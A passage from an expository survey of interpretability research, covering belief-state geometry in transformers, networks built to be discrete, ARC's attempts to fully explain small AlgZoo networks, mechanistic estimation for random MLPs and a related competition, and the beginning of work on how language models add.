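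But results on Mess3 cannot show that the network represents beliefs rather than only next-letter probabilities. The two are linear functions of each other, so a linear map that recovers one also recovers the other. A second process, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR, avoids this problem. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the string began can have 36 different beliefs, and many of these give the same prediction for the next bit. In a transformer trained on this process, distances between activations followed distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-bit predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The researchers found the beliefs only when they combined the activations from all the layers.

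This process has only 36 beliefs, so its optimal predictor is a finite-state machine. The same formula therefore gives a discrete description for one process and a continuous one for another.

Shai and colleagues established what the activations represent, but did not test how the network updates that representation. Their theory doesn't require the representation to be linear, since a hand-built transformer predicts the XOR process perfectly without a linear one. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) studies the update mechanism and interprets attention as moving information within the space of beliefs to build the final geometry.

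Two later papers looked for the same geometry in language models, which also represent other continuous quantities along curves. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 20,000-letter strings from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The language models had to work out each process from the string alone. By the last 5,000 letters, a linear map recovered the correct beliefs from the best layer with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

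These figures probably overstate how much the models track. For three of the four families of processes, the researchers could recover surprisingly accurate beliefs even when the letters in a string were independent of each other. The recovered beliefs were more accurate in most cases for strings from the real process, which is more convincing evidence of tracking. The predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically about as good as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Such a predictor is a finite-state machine, so the model's output alone gives little reason to prefer the continuous description.

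Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations directly. When they replaced the belief at the last ten positions with another, the model's prediction shifted towards the one the new belief implies. A random belief did not have this effect. However, changing the belief normally changes the next-letter probabilities too, and they acknowledge that those probabilities alone could explain the shift.

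*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) studies a network trained on natural-looking text that is influenced by a hidden variable with eight states. A linear map recovered a noisy version of the correct beliefs about the state from this network. R² was only about 0.08 lower for a control network that had seen the eight states equally often. The researchers attribute this difference to the first network's knowledge of how one state constrains the next, so most of the result seems to come from recognising the current state from the text.

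### Building discreteness in

Small errors in a continuous state can build up over a long input, so several researchers have designed networks whose states are discrete or can easily become discrete.

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to operate on an unlimited grid of symbols. At each step the network reads one symbol x, updates its state h by h_new = A[x]·h, and chooses a symbol to write and a direction to move. The network is exactly a finite-state machine if h and each column of every matrix A[x] always consist of a single 1 and otherwise 0s. The training data contain the symbols a hand-written program read and wrote and the moves it made, but not its internal states. After training on 25 examples of binary addition with at most three digits per number, some networks passed every test up to 5,000 digits.

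Tests of this kind cannot prove that a network is always right. The researchers proved that no algorithm can take any two such machines and compute an input length such that, if the machines agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on all inputs. They also built an adding machine that works correctly on numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones.

They therefore extracted finite-state machines from the trained networks in two ways. One method groups nearby state vectors and shrinks the groups until each combination of group and symbol leads to only one next group. The other uses a softmax version of the network, in which every column of A[x] is a probability distribution. Further training pushes these probabilities towards 0 and 1, and the extracted machine keeps only the largest one in each column. Eight proofs show that extracted machines match the hand-written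 programs exactly on every valid input. The proofs cover binary and decimal addition and multiplication, and a program that can simulate any Turing machine. GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers checked them, and software verifies the finite lists of transitions.

These guarantees apply to the networks only under further assumptions. For the softmax version, suppose that the state vector always stays within ε of the correct discrete state, and that rounding changes each score by at most ρ. If the right action always leads by a margin μ greater than ε + 2ρ, the network and the extracted machine choose the same actions. This resembles the margin argument for permutations, but here ε has to hold for inputs of every length. Papazov and colleagues support that assumption with experiments but have not proved it, so the exact guarantee covers only the extracted machine.

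Forcing a network to be nearly discrete can also make it harder to train. The ordinary version learned decimal arithmetic, but the softmax version could not fit even small training sets for it. The researchers extracted discrete machines for decimal arithmetic from the ordinary networks, so such machines exist, and the difficulty was in finding them under the softmax constraint.

In other cases only the discrete version generalises. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) describes a network with a memory indexed by "clocks", which are sets of cycles with periods such as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. By the Chinese remainder theorem, these five cycles have 2,310 distinct combined readings. The network moves the clocks but has no direct access to their readings. It can retrieve only what it stored the last time a clock had a matching reading. With exact matching, 27 of the 30 runs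 that fitted strings of up to 40 symbols also worked on strings of up to 500, compared with none of the 19 transformer runs that fitted the same training lengths. With blurred matching, every run still fitted the training lengths, but accuracy at length 500 was only 48% to 71% on the tasks that required memory. The exact memory was part of the design, and the network had to learn only how to use it.

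Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, built still more of the algorithm into their network. Insertion sort takes each number and moves it left past any larger neighbours. A standard network trained to imitate these steps took a shortcut. On half of 64 test sequences, its activations contained the sorted order after four steps, though insertion sort needed at least 14 steps on all of them.

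In their own network, each position in the sequence has one of six discrete states, which mark roles such as "the number now being inserted". The numbers remain real-valued, but the network receives the result of each comparison as a single bit and only has to decide whether to swap. After every step, it converts its activations back into discrete states. After training only on sequences of 16 numbers, it correctly sorted every test sequence of 64 and 128 numbers.

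To achieve this, the network needed a direct training signal for when a number had reached its place, as well as discrete states. Without that signal it sorted no sequences correctly, even at length 16. The researchers had supplied the states, the comparisons and the correct result of each step, so the experiment shows that a network can learn to follow a known discrete algorithm, not that it would discover one. They also do not prove that the network sorts longer sequences correctly. It detects that a number has reached its place by taking a softmax-weighted average over all neighbouring pairs, and the weight on the relevant pair could shrink as the sequence grows.

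## Finding the second-largest number: from 10 to 432 parameters

A few lines of code can find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The program reads the numbers in order and remembers the two largest so far, with their positions. Its description is short even though it must store real numbers, which a finite set of states cannot do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, trained small recurrent networks on this task and tried to explain them completely. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of these and other networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC fully understands the one with 10 weights, more or less understands one with 32, and has failed to fully understand one with 432.

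All three networks read one number x at a time and use the recurrent update h_new = ReLU(W·h_old + U·x), with h starting at zero. After the last number, the logits are V·h, with one logit for each position. A network with d hidden units that reads n numbers has d weights in U, d² in W and nd in V. The three networks have 2, 4 and 16 hidden units and read 2, 3 and 10 numbers, respectively. ARC measures their accuracy on numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

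### Explanations as estimates

Gross and colleagues judged an explanation by the proof it supports, while ARC judges it by the mechanistic estimate it supports. A mechanistic estimate is a prediction of a network's average behaviour, such as its accuracy, deduced from the weights but without a guarantee. To make one, researchers presume that the unexplained parts of the network are unstructured until somebody points out some structure, whereas a proof has to cover the worst case. People reason in the same way when they guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody has proved.

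Running the network on random inputs also gives an estimate, but this assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC does not allow that assumption for the network or any part of it. Even if two units rise and fall together on 100 inputs, one has to deduce from the weights that they do so in general. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, unless the network's structure also gave a reason to expect 1 elsewhere.

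Bad mechanistic estimates are easy to make. For example, one could guess without any analysis that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. ARC therefore compares an estimate's squared error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat. Testing a network with accuracy α on N random inputs gives an expected squared error of α(1 − α)/N. One run of the 432-weight network takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, and 10,000 runs typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

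ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling if it has suitable advice about the network's structure. This is the matching sampling principle. The advice, π, can be no longer than some constant multiple of the weights, θ. It could still cheat by simply stating the average output, so ARC splits the input into two parts, c and x, and asks for the average over x at randomly chosen values of c. In the time it takes to run the network M about 1/ε² times, the estimator G must achieve

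E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε²·E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]],

where E is an average and Var a variance. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from 1/ε² random samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes estimates that beat sampling on wide untrained networks, but training adds structure that an estimator has to take into account.

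### Counting surprise

ARC uses surprise accounting to test for full understanding, which requires more than beating sampling. The method adds the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning how many things in it happened to work out for no apparent reason, to the surprise that remains once one has the explanation. These correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but have the advantage that both are measured in bits.

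ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) works through an example with a logic circuit that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs contributes one bit of surprise, for a total of 256. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs. Stating this takes one bit and brings the total down to about 107.25. The circuit's two halves also have matching patterns of NOT gates. Stating this takes another 15 bits but reduces the surprise by only slightly more than that, so the total is still about 107.17. Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR, which takes 7 more bits to state. Together, these observations show that one half always computes the opposite of the other, so one of them must be TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits. Of these,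 15 describe the matching NOT gates, which barely lowered the total until the last observation was added.

An explanation counts as full understanding if its total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. By this standard, a lookup table can be a good explanation if no other explanation has lower total surprise.

### Ten weights

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. The network is right if the difference between its logits, Δ = logit₁ − logit₀, is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

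Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant does not change the network's output. ARC used this to rescale the input weights to exactly +1 and −1. After the first number, one unit then holds x₀ if it is positive, and the other holds −x₀ if x₀ is negative. The table W has the form

W = (−p, q; r, −s),

with one row for each unit, where p and s are between 0 and 1 and q and r are at least 1. After the second number, the units hold

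ReLU(x₁ − p·x₀) and ReLU(r·x₀ − x₁) if x₀ is positive,

ReLU(x₁ − q·x₀) and ReLU(s·x₀ − x₁) if x₀ is negative.

Because of the signs of the output weights, Δ equals B times the second unit minus A times the first, where A and B are positive. Each ReLU is either on or off, so the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and Δ is linear in each.

| Region | Δ | Sign of Δ |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ > 0, x₁ below p·x₀ | B(r·x₀ − x₁) | Positive, correct |
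| x₀ > 0, x₁ between p·x₀ and r·x₀ | (Ap + Br)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ | Depends on the weights |
| x₀ > 0, x₁ above r·x₀ | A(p·x₀ − x₁) | Negative, correct |
| x₀ < 0, x₁ above s·x₀ | A(q·x₀ − x₁) | Negative, correct |
| x₀ < 0, x₁ between q·x₀ and s·x₀ | (Aq + Bs)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ | Depends on the weights |
| x₀ < 0, x₁ below q·x₀ | B(s·x₀ − x₁) | Positive, correct |

Errors can occur only in the two middle wedges, which contain the line x₀ = x₁. If the two coefficients there were equal, Δ would be proportional to x₀ − x₁ and always have the right sign. In the trained network they differ by about one part in 2¹¹, so the answer switches along a line whose slope is off by 2⁻¹¹. Near a slope of 1, this tilts the line by half as much, 2⁻¹² radians. The two wedges together give an error region of 2⁻¹¹ radians out of a full circle of 2π. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction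 from the origin, so the error rate is

2⁻¹¹ / 2π ≈ 1/13,000,

which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. Computing the coefficients more precisely would give the accuracy exactly, up to rounding, so here the estimate is practically a proof.

ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise. Checking the signs of all ten weights and whether each entry of W is larger or smaller than 1 in size accounts for 14 bits. Checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer wedges accounts for 4, and the two near-equalities account for 11 each. (From the table, 36 bits seem to be enough, because the ratios in the outer wedges are r, p, q and s, whose sizes ARC had already checked.) ARC thinks its count plausibly matches the optimisation that training applied, since training probably had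 to push the coefficients in the middle wedges together. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable saying that it fully understands the network.

The analysis also shows how to improve the network by hand. If p, q, r and s are exactly 1, the middle wedges disappear, and the two units hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). With output weights of (+1, −1; −1, +1), the logits are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, and the network is right on every input except ties.

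### Thirty-two weights

The network with four units and three numbers is right 98.5% of the time. One could again check its linear regions one by one, but their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. The surprise from checking them all would soon far exceed the number of bits in the weights, which is an upper limit on the optimisation that went into choosing them. ARC already considers a list of regions an inadequate explanation for this network.

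ARC instead used approximate symmetries. The hand-built network for two numbers has an exact symmetry. Reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the values of the two hidden units and reverses the answer, so it is enough to check the inputs with positive x₀. If a trained network has such a symmetry only approximately, one calculation can still replace several, with a small error. This saves computation and also reduces the surprise, because fewer separate facts have to hold.

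ARC made two estimates of the accuracy, which exploit different symmetries and need different amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. Because a single estimate might be close by luck, ARC added noise to the weights many times and averaged the squared error over the altered networks. It calls its understanding "more-or-less" full because it is less clear than for the 10-weight network that the surprise is low enough. This is difficult to judge for any network because it requires a figure for how much optimisation training applied. Even for the smallest network, ARC could say only that the surprise and the amount of optimisation plausibly match. The analysis also led to a hand-built version with 99.99% accuracy.

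### 432 weights

The 16-unit network, which reads ten numbers, is right 95.3% of the time. Each unit is either on or off at each of the ten steps, giving 160 on-or-off states and up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, though many cannot occur. ARC therefore gave up on listing regions and looked for features in the hidden state.

Units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other units. After rescaling, their updates are approximately

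u₂ ← ReLU(u₂ + u₄)

u₄ ← ReLU(x − u₂ − u₄).

Let m be the largest number so far, or zero if none is positive. Suppose u₂ + u₄ equals m before the network reads the next number, x. Then u₂ becomes m, and u₄ becomes ReLU(x − m) = max(x, m) − m, the amount, if any, by which x exceeds the old maximum. Their sum is now max(x, m), the new maximum. Both units start at zero, so by induction their sum is always the running maximum.

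Units 6, 7 and 1 build on this pair:

u₆ ← ReLU(u₂ − x)

u₇ ← ReLU(u₂ + u₄ − x)

u₁ ← ReLU(u₂ + u₄ + u₆ − u₇ − x).

The same identity makes u₇ the running maximum minus the latest number. Unit 6 does the same but leaves the previous number out of the maximum, because u₂ lags one step behind. Unit 1 leaves out the number before that. For the inputs 0.5, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.8, the ideal values after each step are as follows.

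| Input | u₂ | u₄ | u₆ | u₇ | u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

In the last row, adding the latest number to u₇ gives 1.2, the overall maximum. Adding it to u₁ gives 0.8, the maximum with 1.2 left out. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. The result is then the second-largest number, as long as that number is positive.

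ARC extended the idea to a hand-built network that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. It needs 22 hidden units, so the trained network, which has 16, can't be a copy of it. ARC has not matched most of the trained units to hand-built ones. ARC's analysis covers five trained units with relatively few strong connections, and most of the other 11 are more densely connected. Each formula is also only approximate, and the neglected errors matter more for units that depend on several others.

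ARC has therefore not been able to turn this partial understanding into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. Assuming that the network always answers correctly gives an estimate of 100%, which is 4.7 percentage points too high. Testing the network on about 20 random inputs would typically give an equally accurate estimate. Using the hand-built network's 99% accuracy as the estimate would be about as accurate as testing on 33 random inputs.

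### Attempts by readers

ARC challenged readers to find a method for this network that matches sampling, with the error again averaged over noisy versions of the weights. Several replied in the comments on *AlgZoo* (2026).

One reader studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8. The input each of them receives from the hidden state is close to

a(δ)·M + b(δ)·max(S, 0),

where M and S are the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and δ is the number of steps since the largest appeared. The coefficients a and b differ from unit to unit. The formula fits with an R² of 0.992, although this falls to about 0.95 for some subsets of the data. It agrees well with ARC's derivation, because a leave-one-out maximum equals M for every δ except the one at which it omits the largest number, where it equals S. The reader had not examined most of the other units and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest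 number's position.

A second reader worked on the position. The hidden state moves along a spiral at each step, and the output weights convert its angle into logits for the positions. The spiral has nearly the same shape whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. An offset about a quarter of the spiral's size distinguishes the two cases by raising the logit for one position and lowering it for the other. So the network seems to represent a whole number from 0 to 9 as an angle, much as networks that add modulo a prime do. Removing almost any unit hurt accuracy badly, which suggests that the 11 densely connected units contribute to the computation.

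ARC asked whether the reader could turn this into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader then worked out which units are on at each step. Once the set of active units is fixed, every step is a matrix multiplication, and the steps after the second of the two large numbers combine into a single matrix. When the largest number comes first, three directions account for 94% to 98% of the variance in the logits. When the second-largest comes first, one direction accounts for 87% to 93%.

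This is a real simplification, but the calculation takes only the two largest numbers as input. The same reader had found that the network gets every answer right when the other eight are set to zero. Its errors on ordinary sequences, which it gets wrong 4.7% of the time, must therefore come from the effects of the smaller numbers. Because the analysis leaves those effects out, it can't predict the errors, though it helps explain how the network gets the other answers right.

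In a comment on *Returning to ARC* (2026), an announcement by ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, another reader reported using an unreleased tool to compute the network's accuracy exactly from its weights. According to the comment, the network errs only when two numbers adjacent in rank are too close to separate. The tool's figure, 0.953019, matches the sampled accuracy to all six digits. An independent random sample would need tens of billions of inputs to match the true value that closely, so both figures probably come from the same inputs. If so, the tool classifies observed errors rather than predicting how often they occur. The comment also omits the comparison of error against computation that the challenge requires.

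The challenge still appears to be open, since ARC's blog listed no solution in late September 2026. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, ARC wrote that it could not yet succeed even for the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. ARC had already analyzed the two smallest networks, so it presumably meant explaining the models with a general, scalable method rather than by hand.

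### Whether the standard is too strict

A description in terms of running maxima and a spiral might satisfy someone who wants to know what method the 432-weight network uses. In any other science, an explanation can be useful without predicting every error. A reader of *Returning to ARC* suggested starting with very small models and dropping unnecessarily fine detail as the models grow.

ARC replied that it wants an exhaustive, fine-grained understanding and does not expect to ever leave out detail. It plans to handle larger models by using more computation. It does distinguish between the structure a network has learned and the unstructured detail of its behaviour, which is practically endless. In its view, an explanation should capture all of the structure, while an estimator should capture the unstructured detail more finely as it is given more computation.

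ARC is this strict because it wants to estimate the probability of rare, catastrophic outputs. Suppose that an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. ARC points out that someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results. But if the conditions were even slightly correlated, the true probability could be many times higher than that product, so a description that is right about the main mechanism but vague about the rest would be of little use.

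In another respect, ARC's standard is more lenient than usual. An explanation may be as large as the network itself and incomprehensible to people, provided that an algorithm can use it. ARC therefore calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability. An outside explainer, *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, welcomes the attempt to replace phrases such as "complete reverse-engineering" with a clear goal for the field.

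The strict standard seems justified for predicting rare failures but excessive for learning which algorithm a network uses. A more serious doubt is whether anyone can meet it for trained networks of realistic size. Meeting it depends on finding structure and converting that structure into advice for an estimator. ARC acknowledged in 2026 that it did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of that kind.

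## Random networks: estimating behaviour from the weights

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers and contain no algorithm to find. ARC can still predict such a network's average output from its weights. If the network is wide and not too deep, this takes less computation than running it on sampled inputs. ARC treats random networks as the base case for its work on trained ones, because every network starts out random.

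*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* studies MLPs with n units in every layer. Each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and then stays fixed. The task is to estimate each output's average over standard normal inputs. That average differs from network to network, so an estimator has to use the actual weights.

### Many small contributions

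A unit in a wide layer adds up hundreds of weighted activations. Each contributes little and most pairs are nearly uncorrelated, so the total is close to normally distributed, and its mean and variance describe it almost completely. Similarly, nobody can explain why a particular coin toss came up heads, but 10,000 tosses will usually give between 4,900 and 5,100 heads.

The activations all depend on the same inputs, so they are not independent. Treating them as independent anyway is an example of the presumption of independence, which *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes. Under this presumption, we assume that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a relation, and then we correct the estimate.

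Prime numbers give a simple example. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about one x in 191. But a prime that large is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to one in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate to one in 127, and doing the same for all larger primes gives about one in 145, which is close to the true frequency.

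An estimate of this kind can be badly wrong. ARC conjectures that whenever this happens, there is a structural reason that somebody could find and add to the estimate (the no-coincidence principle).

A random network has no compact description in the usual sense, because no program much shorter than the list of weights can reproduce them. But saying that the weights are random covers nearly everything worth knowing about them. ARC relates this to sophistication, which is roughly the length of a description that leaves out whatever looks random, and which is almost zero for random weights.

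### Propagating means and covariances

ARC's method is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it. The method starts from the known cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input.

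In the second-order version, matrix multiplication is the easy step. If the activations have means μ and a covariance table Σ, then multiplying them by W gives means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ. For the ReLU, the method treats each unit's input z as normal, with the mean μ and standard deviation σ it has just calculated. Then

mean of ReLU(z) = μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ)

mean of ReLU(z)² = (μ² + σ²)·Φ(μ/σ) + μσ·φ(μ/σ),

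where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and φ(t) is its density at t. Subtracting the square of the first mean from the second gives the variance. The covariance of two different units is approximately their covariance before the ReLU times the two probabilities of being on, Φ(μᵢ/σᵢ)·Φ(μⱼ/σⱼ).

Suppose two hidden units receive z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. Since Φ(0) = 0.5 and φ(0) ≈ 0.399, after the ReLU each unit has mean 0.399 and variance 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341. The estimated covariance after the ReLU is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the exact value is 0.18.

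A unit in the next layer then receives the first unit's activation minus half of the second's. Its mean is about 0.199, its variance is 0.341 + 0.25 × 0.341 − 0.15 ≈ 0.276, and its standard deviation is 0.525. After the ReLU, the formula gives a mean of

0.199 × 0.648 + 0.525 × 0.371 ≈ 0.324.

The true average is 0.261. The estimate is about a quarter too high, mainly because a sum of only two rectified numbers is far from normal. In a layer of 256 units, the sum has 256 terms and a typical covariance is around 1/√256, or 0.06, so both approximations are much more accurate.

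Variances do not shrink as the network gets wider, so they need a more careful calculation. The shortcut for covariances would have given each hidden unit a variance of 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 instead of 0.341. When ARC removed the more careful calculation for such terms, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

Third- and fourth-order versions also track how groups of three or four units vary together. All of these descriptions are continuous, and none is short. At width 256, even the second-order version keeps about 33,000 numbers per layer.

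### Compared with sampling

ARC proved that, for any fixed depth, its best method achieves a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², if ε² is at most of order 1/n². The error is an average over random weights. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of n² operations each, so it takes n times as long. For example, the second-order method multiplies n × n tables, which takes about as long as n runs of the network. Its squared error is of order 1/n², which sampling would need about n² runs to match. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, though ARC believes it could extend the result to others, such as ReLU.

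ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports experiments on ReLU networks up to 256 units wide, with about 17 billion samples per network as the ground truth. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of the estimation methods beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. These comparisons count operations; when compared by running time, the methods often did worse than sampling because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise the code.

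Sampling is weakest for rare events. ARC replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. With 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than always guessing zero once the probability is below about 1 in 5,700, because most such events never appear in the samples. For a similar amount of computation, the third-order method had a relative error below 30% at probabilities a hundred times smaller, around 1 in 570,000. It calculates the tail of a distribution, so it can estimate an event's probability without observing the event. Similarly, one can calculate without sampling that a normal variable exceeds its mean by five standard deviations about 3 times in 10 million.

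### Depth, single networks and training

Each layer's approximation errors carry over into the next. ARC conjectures that the squared error of a method of order K is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and its measurements roughly agree with this. Going from 4 hidden layers to 32 could then multiply a third-order method's squared error by 8³ = 512, whereas sampling error does not grow with depth. At width 256 and eight hidden layers, the fourth-order method was already less efficient than sampling.

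The theorem also gives no guarantee for any single network. If the average squared error is ε², at most 1% of networks can have a squared error above 100ε², but we cannot tell from the calculation whether a particular network is one of them. The verifiers of Gross and colleagues give bounds that hold for every choice of weights, but they have to allow for structureless error.

Training creates the kind of relations between weights that the method assumes are absent. In the networks that add modulo 59, for example, each hidden unit's output phase is about twice its input phase. An estimator that treated the phases as unrelated would predict that the units' contributions to the correct answer cancel and that the network does no better than chance.

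ARC expects a few particular higher-order cumulants to matter much more in trained networks than in random ones. Tracking every higher-order cumulant is impractical, since a full fourth-order table at width 256 has over four billion entries. The estimator would need advice on which ones to track, updated at every training step. One idea is to look for a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could be a typical draw, although ARC does not think this works quite as stated.

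In a small experiment, ARC trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 by minimising a mechanistic estimate of the error instead of a sampled one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. ARC suggests the estimates may get worse as the weights stop being random.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to improve on these methods for deeper random networks. ARC allowed entrants to use any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026).

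Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, after a warm-up with 8 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) set a budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations per network, enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs. An entry's score was its squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the budget it used, or by one half if it used less than half.

The best-performing methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The details come from entrants' own write-ups and cover 50 public networks. They are provisional because only a rerun on fresh networks would decide the prizes, as the organisers told marius_binner in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*.

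One improvement was to space the sample points more evenly. These networks have no bias terms, so doubling an input doubles the output, and only the input's direction needs sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a fixed set of directions that covers the sphere very evenly. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) surveyed this and many other entries. The table gives squared errors before the adjustment for computation.

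| Method | Squared error (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 6.47 |
| Evenly spread directions (skye_nygaard) | 2.42 |
| Evenly spread directions with an analytic correction (Team Puffi) | 1.89 |
| Analytic method without sampling (Team Puffi) | 26.6 |
| Top public score, method unpublished (ednacob) | 0.36 |

In Team Puffi's own tests, its analytic method had 77% less error than ARC's third-order method, but about eight times the error of evenly spread sampling. Analytic estimates were more useful for correcting sampled results. The team reduced the error by about 18% by comparing the sampled averages at layer 9 with an analytic estimate of them and using the difference to adjust the final result. The top entry's method was unpublished when Phase 1 closed, so it is unclear whether that entry used sampling.

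Sampling did so well partly because the budget was large. In jamesrahenry's tests on networks of the Phase 1 size, a basic analytic method and plain sampling were about equally accurate when each used as much computation as 512 runs of the network. The contest allowed over a hundred times as much. Extra runs keep reducing the error of sampling, but an analytic method of a given order has nothing more to calculate. Moving to a higher order helps little at this depth. The first version of *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026) cites an entrant's finding that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32.

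For Phase 2, AIcrowd switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make analytic methods more competitive. These networks have a depth-to-width ratio of 1/64, the same as in ARC's successful tests with four layers of 256 units. If ARC's conjecture about depth is right, analytic methods should do much better on them, though AIcrowd still expected depth to be a challenge.

### Whether sampling is always beatable

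ARC had also made a stronger conjecture than the matching sampling principle, that some mechanistic estimator can always do strictly better than sampling. Here, "strictly better" means that the estimator's squared errors at larger and larger budgets have a finite sum. Sampling's squared errors shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so their sum is infinite.

In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) found estimators that meet this standard for several problems, such as estimating the share of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula. But they also reported a counterexample to the general claim, which an internal OpenAI model had found and which they verified in the proof assistant Lean. The counterexample directly refutes only a version of the conjecture based on how often an estimator looks up parts of the problem, but it makes the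 main version very likely false.

The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues consider it only slight evidence against the principle. They had hoped that the stronger conjecture would provide a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic", so that AI systems could search for good estimators without human judgement. A finite sum would have been an imperfect substitute in any case, because evenly spread sampling often achieves one too but is not mechanistic.

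## Addition in large language models: one algorithm or many rules

Large language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text. Between 2024 and 2025, three groups of researchers described how they do it in ways that sound incompatible. One group described a large collection of rules of thumb, another a single method that adds angles, and the third two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. All three groups studied sums that the model answers in one token, without writing out any working.

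### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) mainly studied Llama3-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights, and repeated the main experiments on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts combined two numbers from 0 to 300 with one of the four arithmetic signs, as in "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the answer, 158, in one prediction.

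They used activation patching to find the parts of the model responsible for the answer. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced the output of a single attention head or MLP layer with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much probability shifted from the first prompt's answer to the second's. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. The MLP layers from about layer 16 of 32 onward produce the answer at that position.

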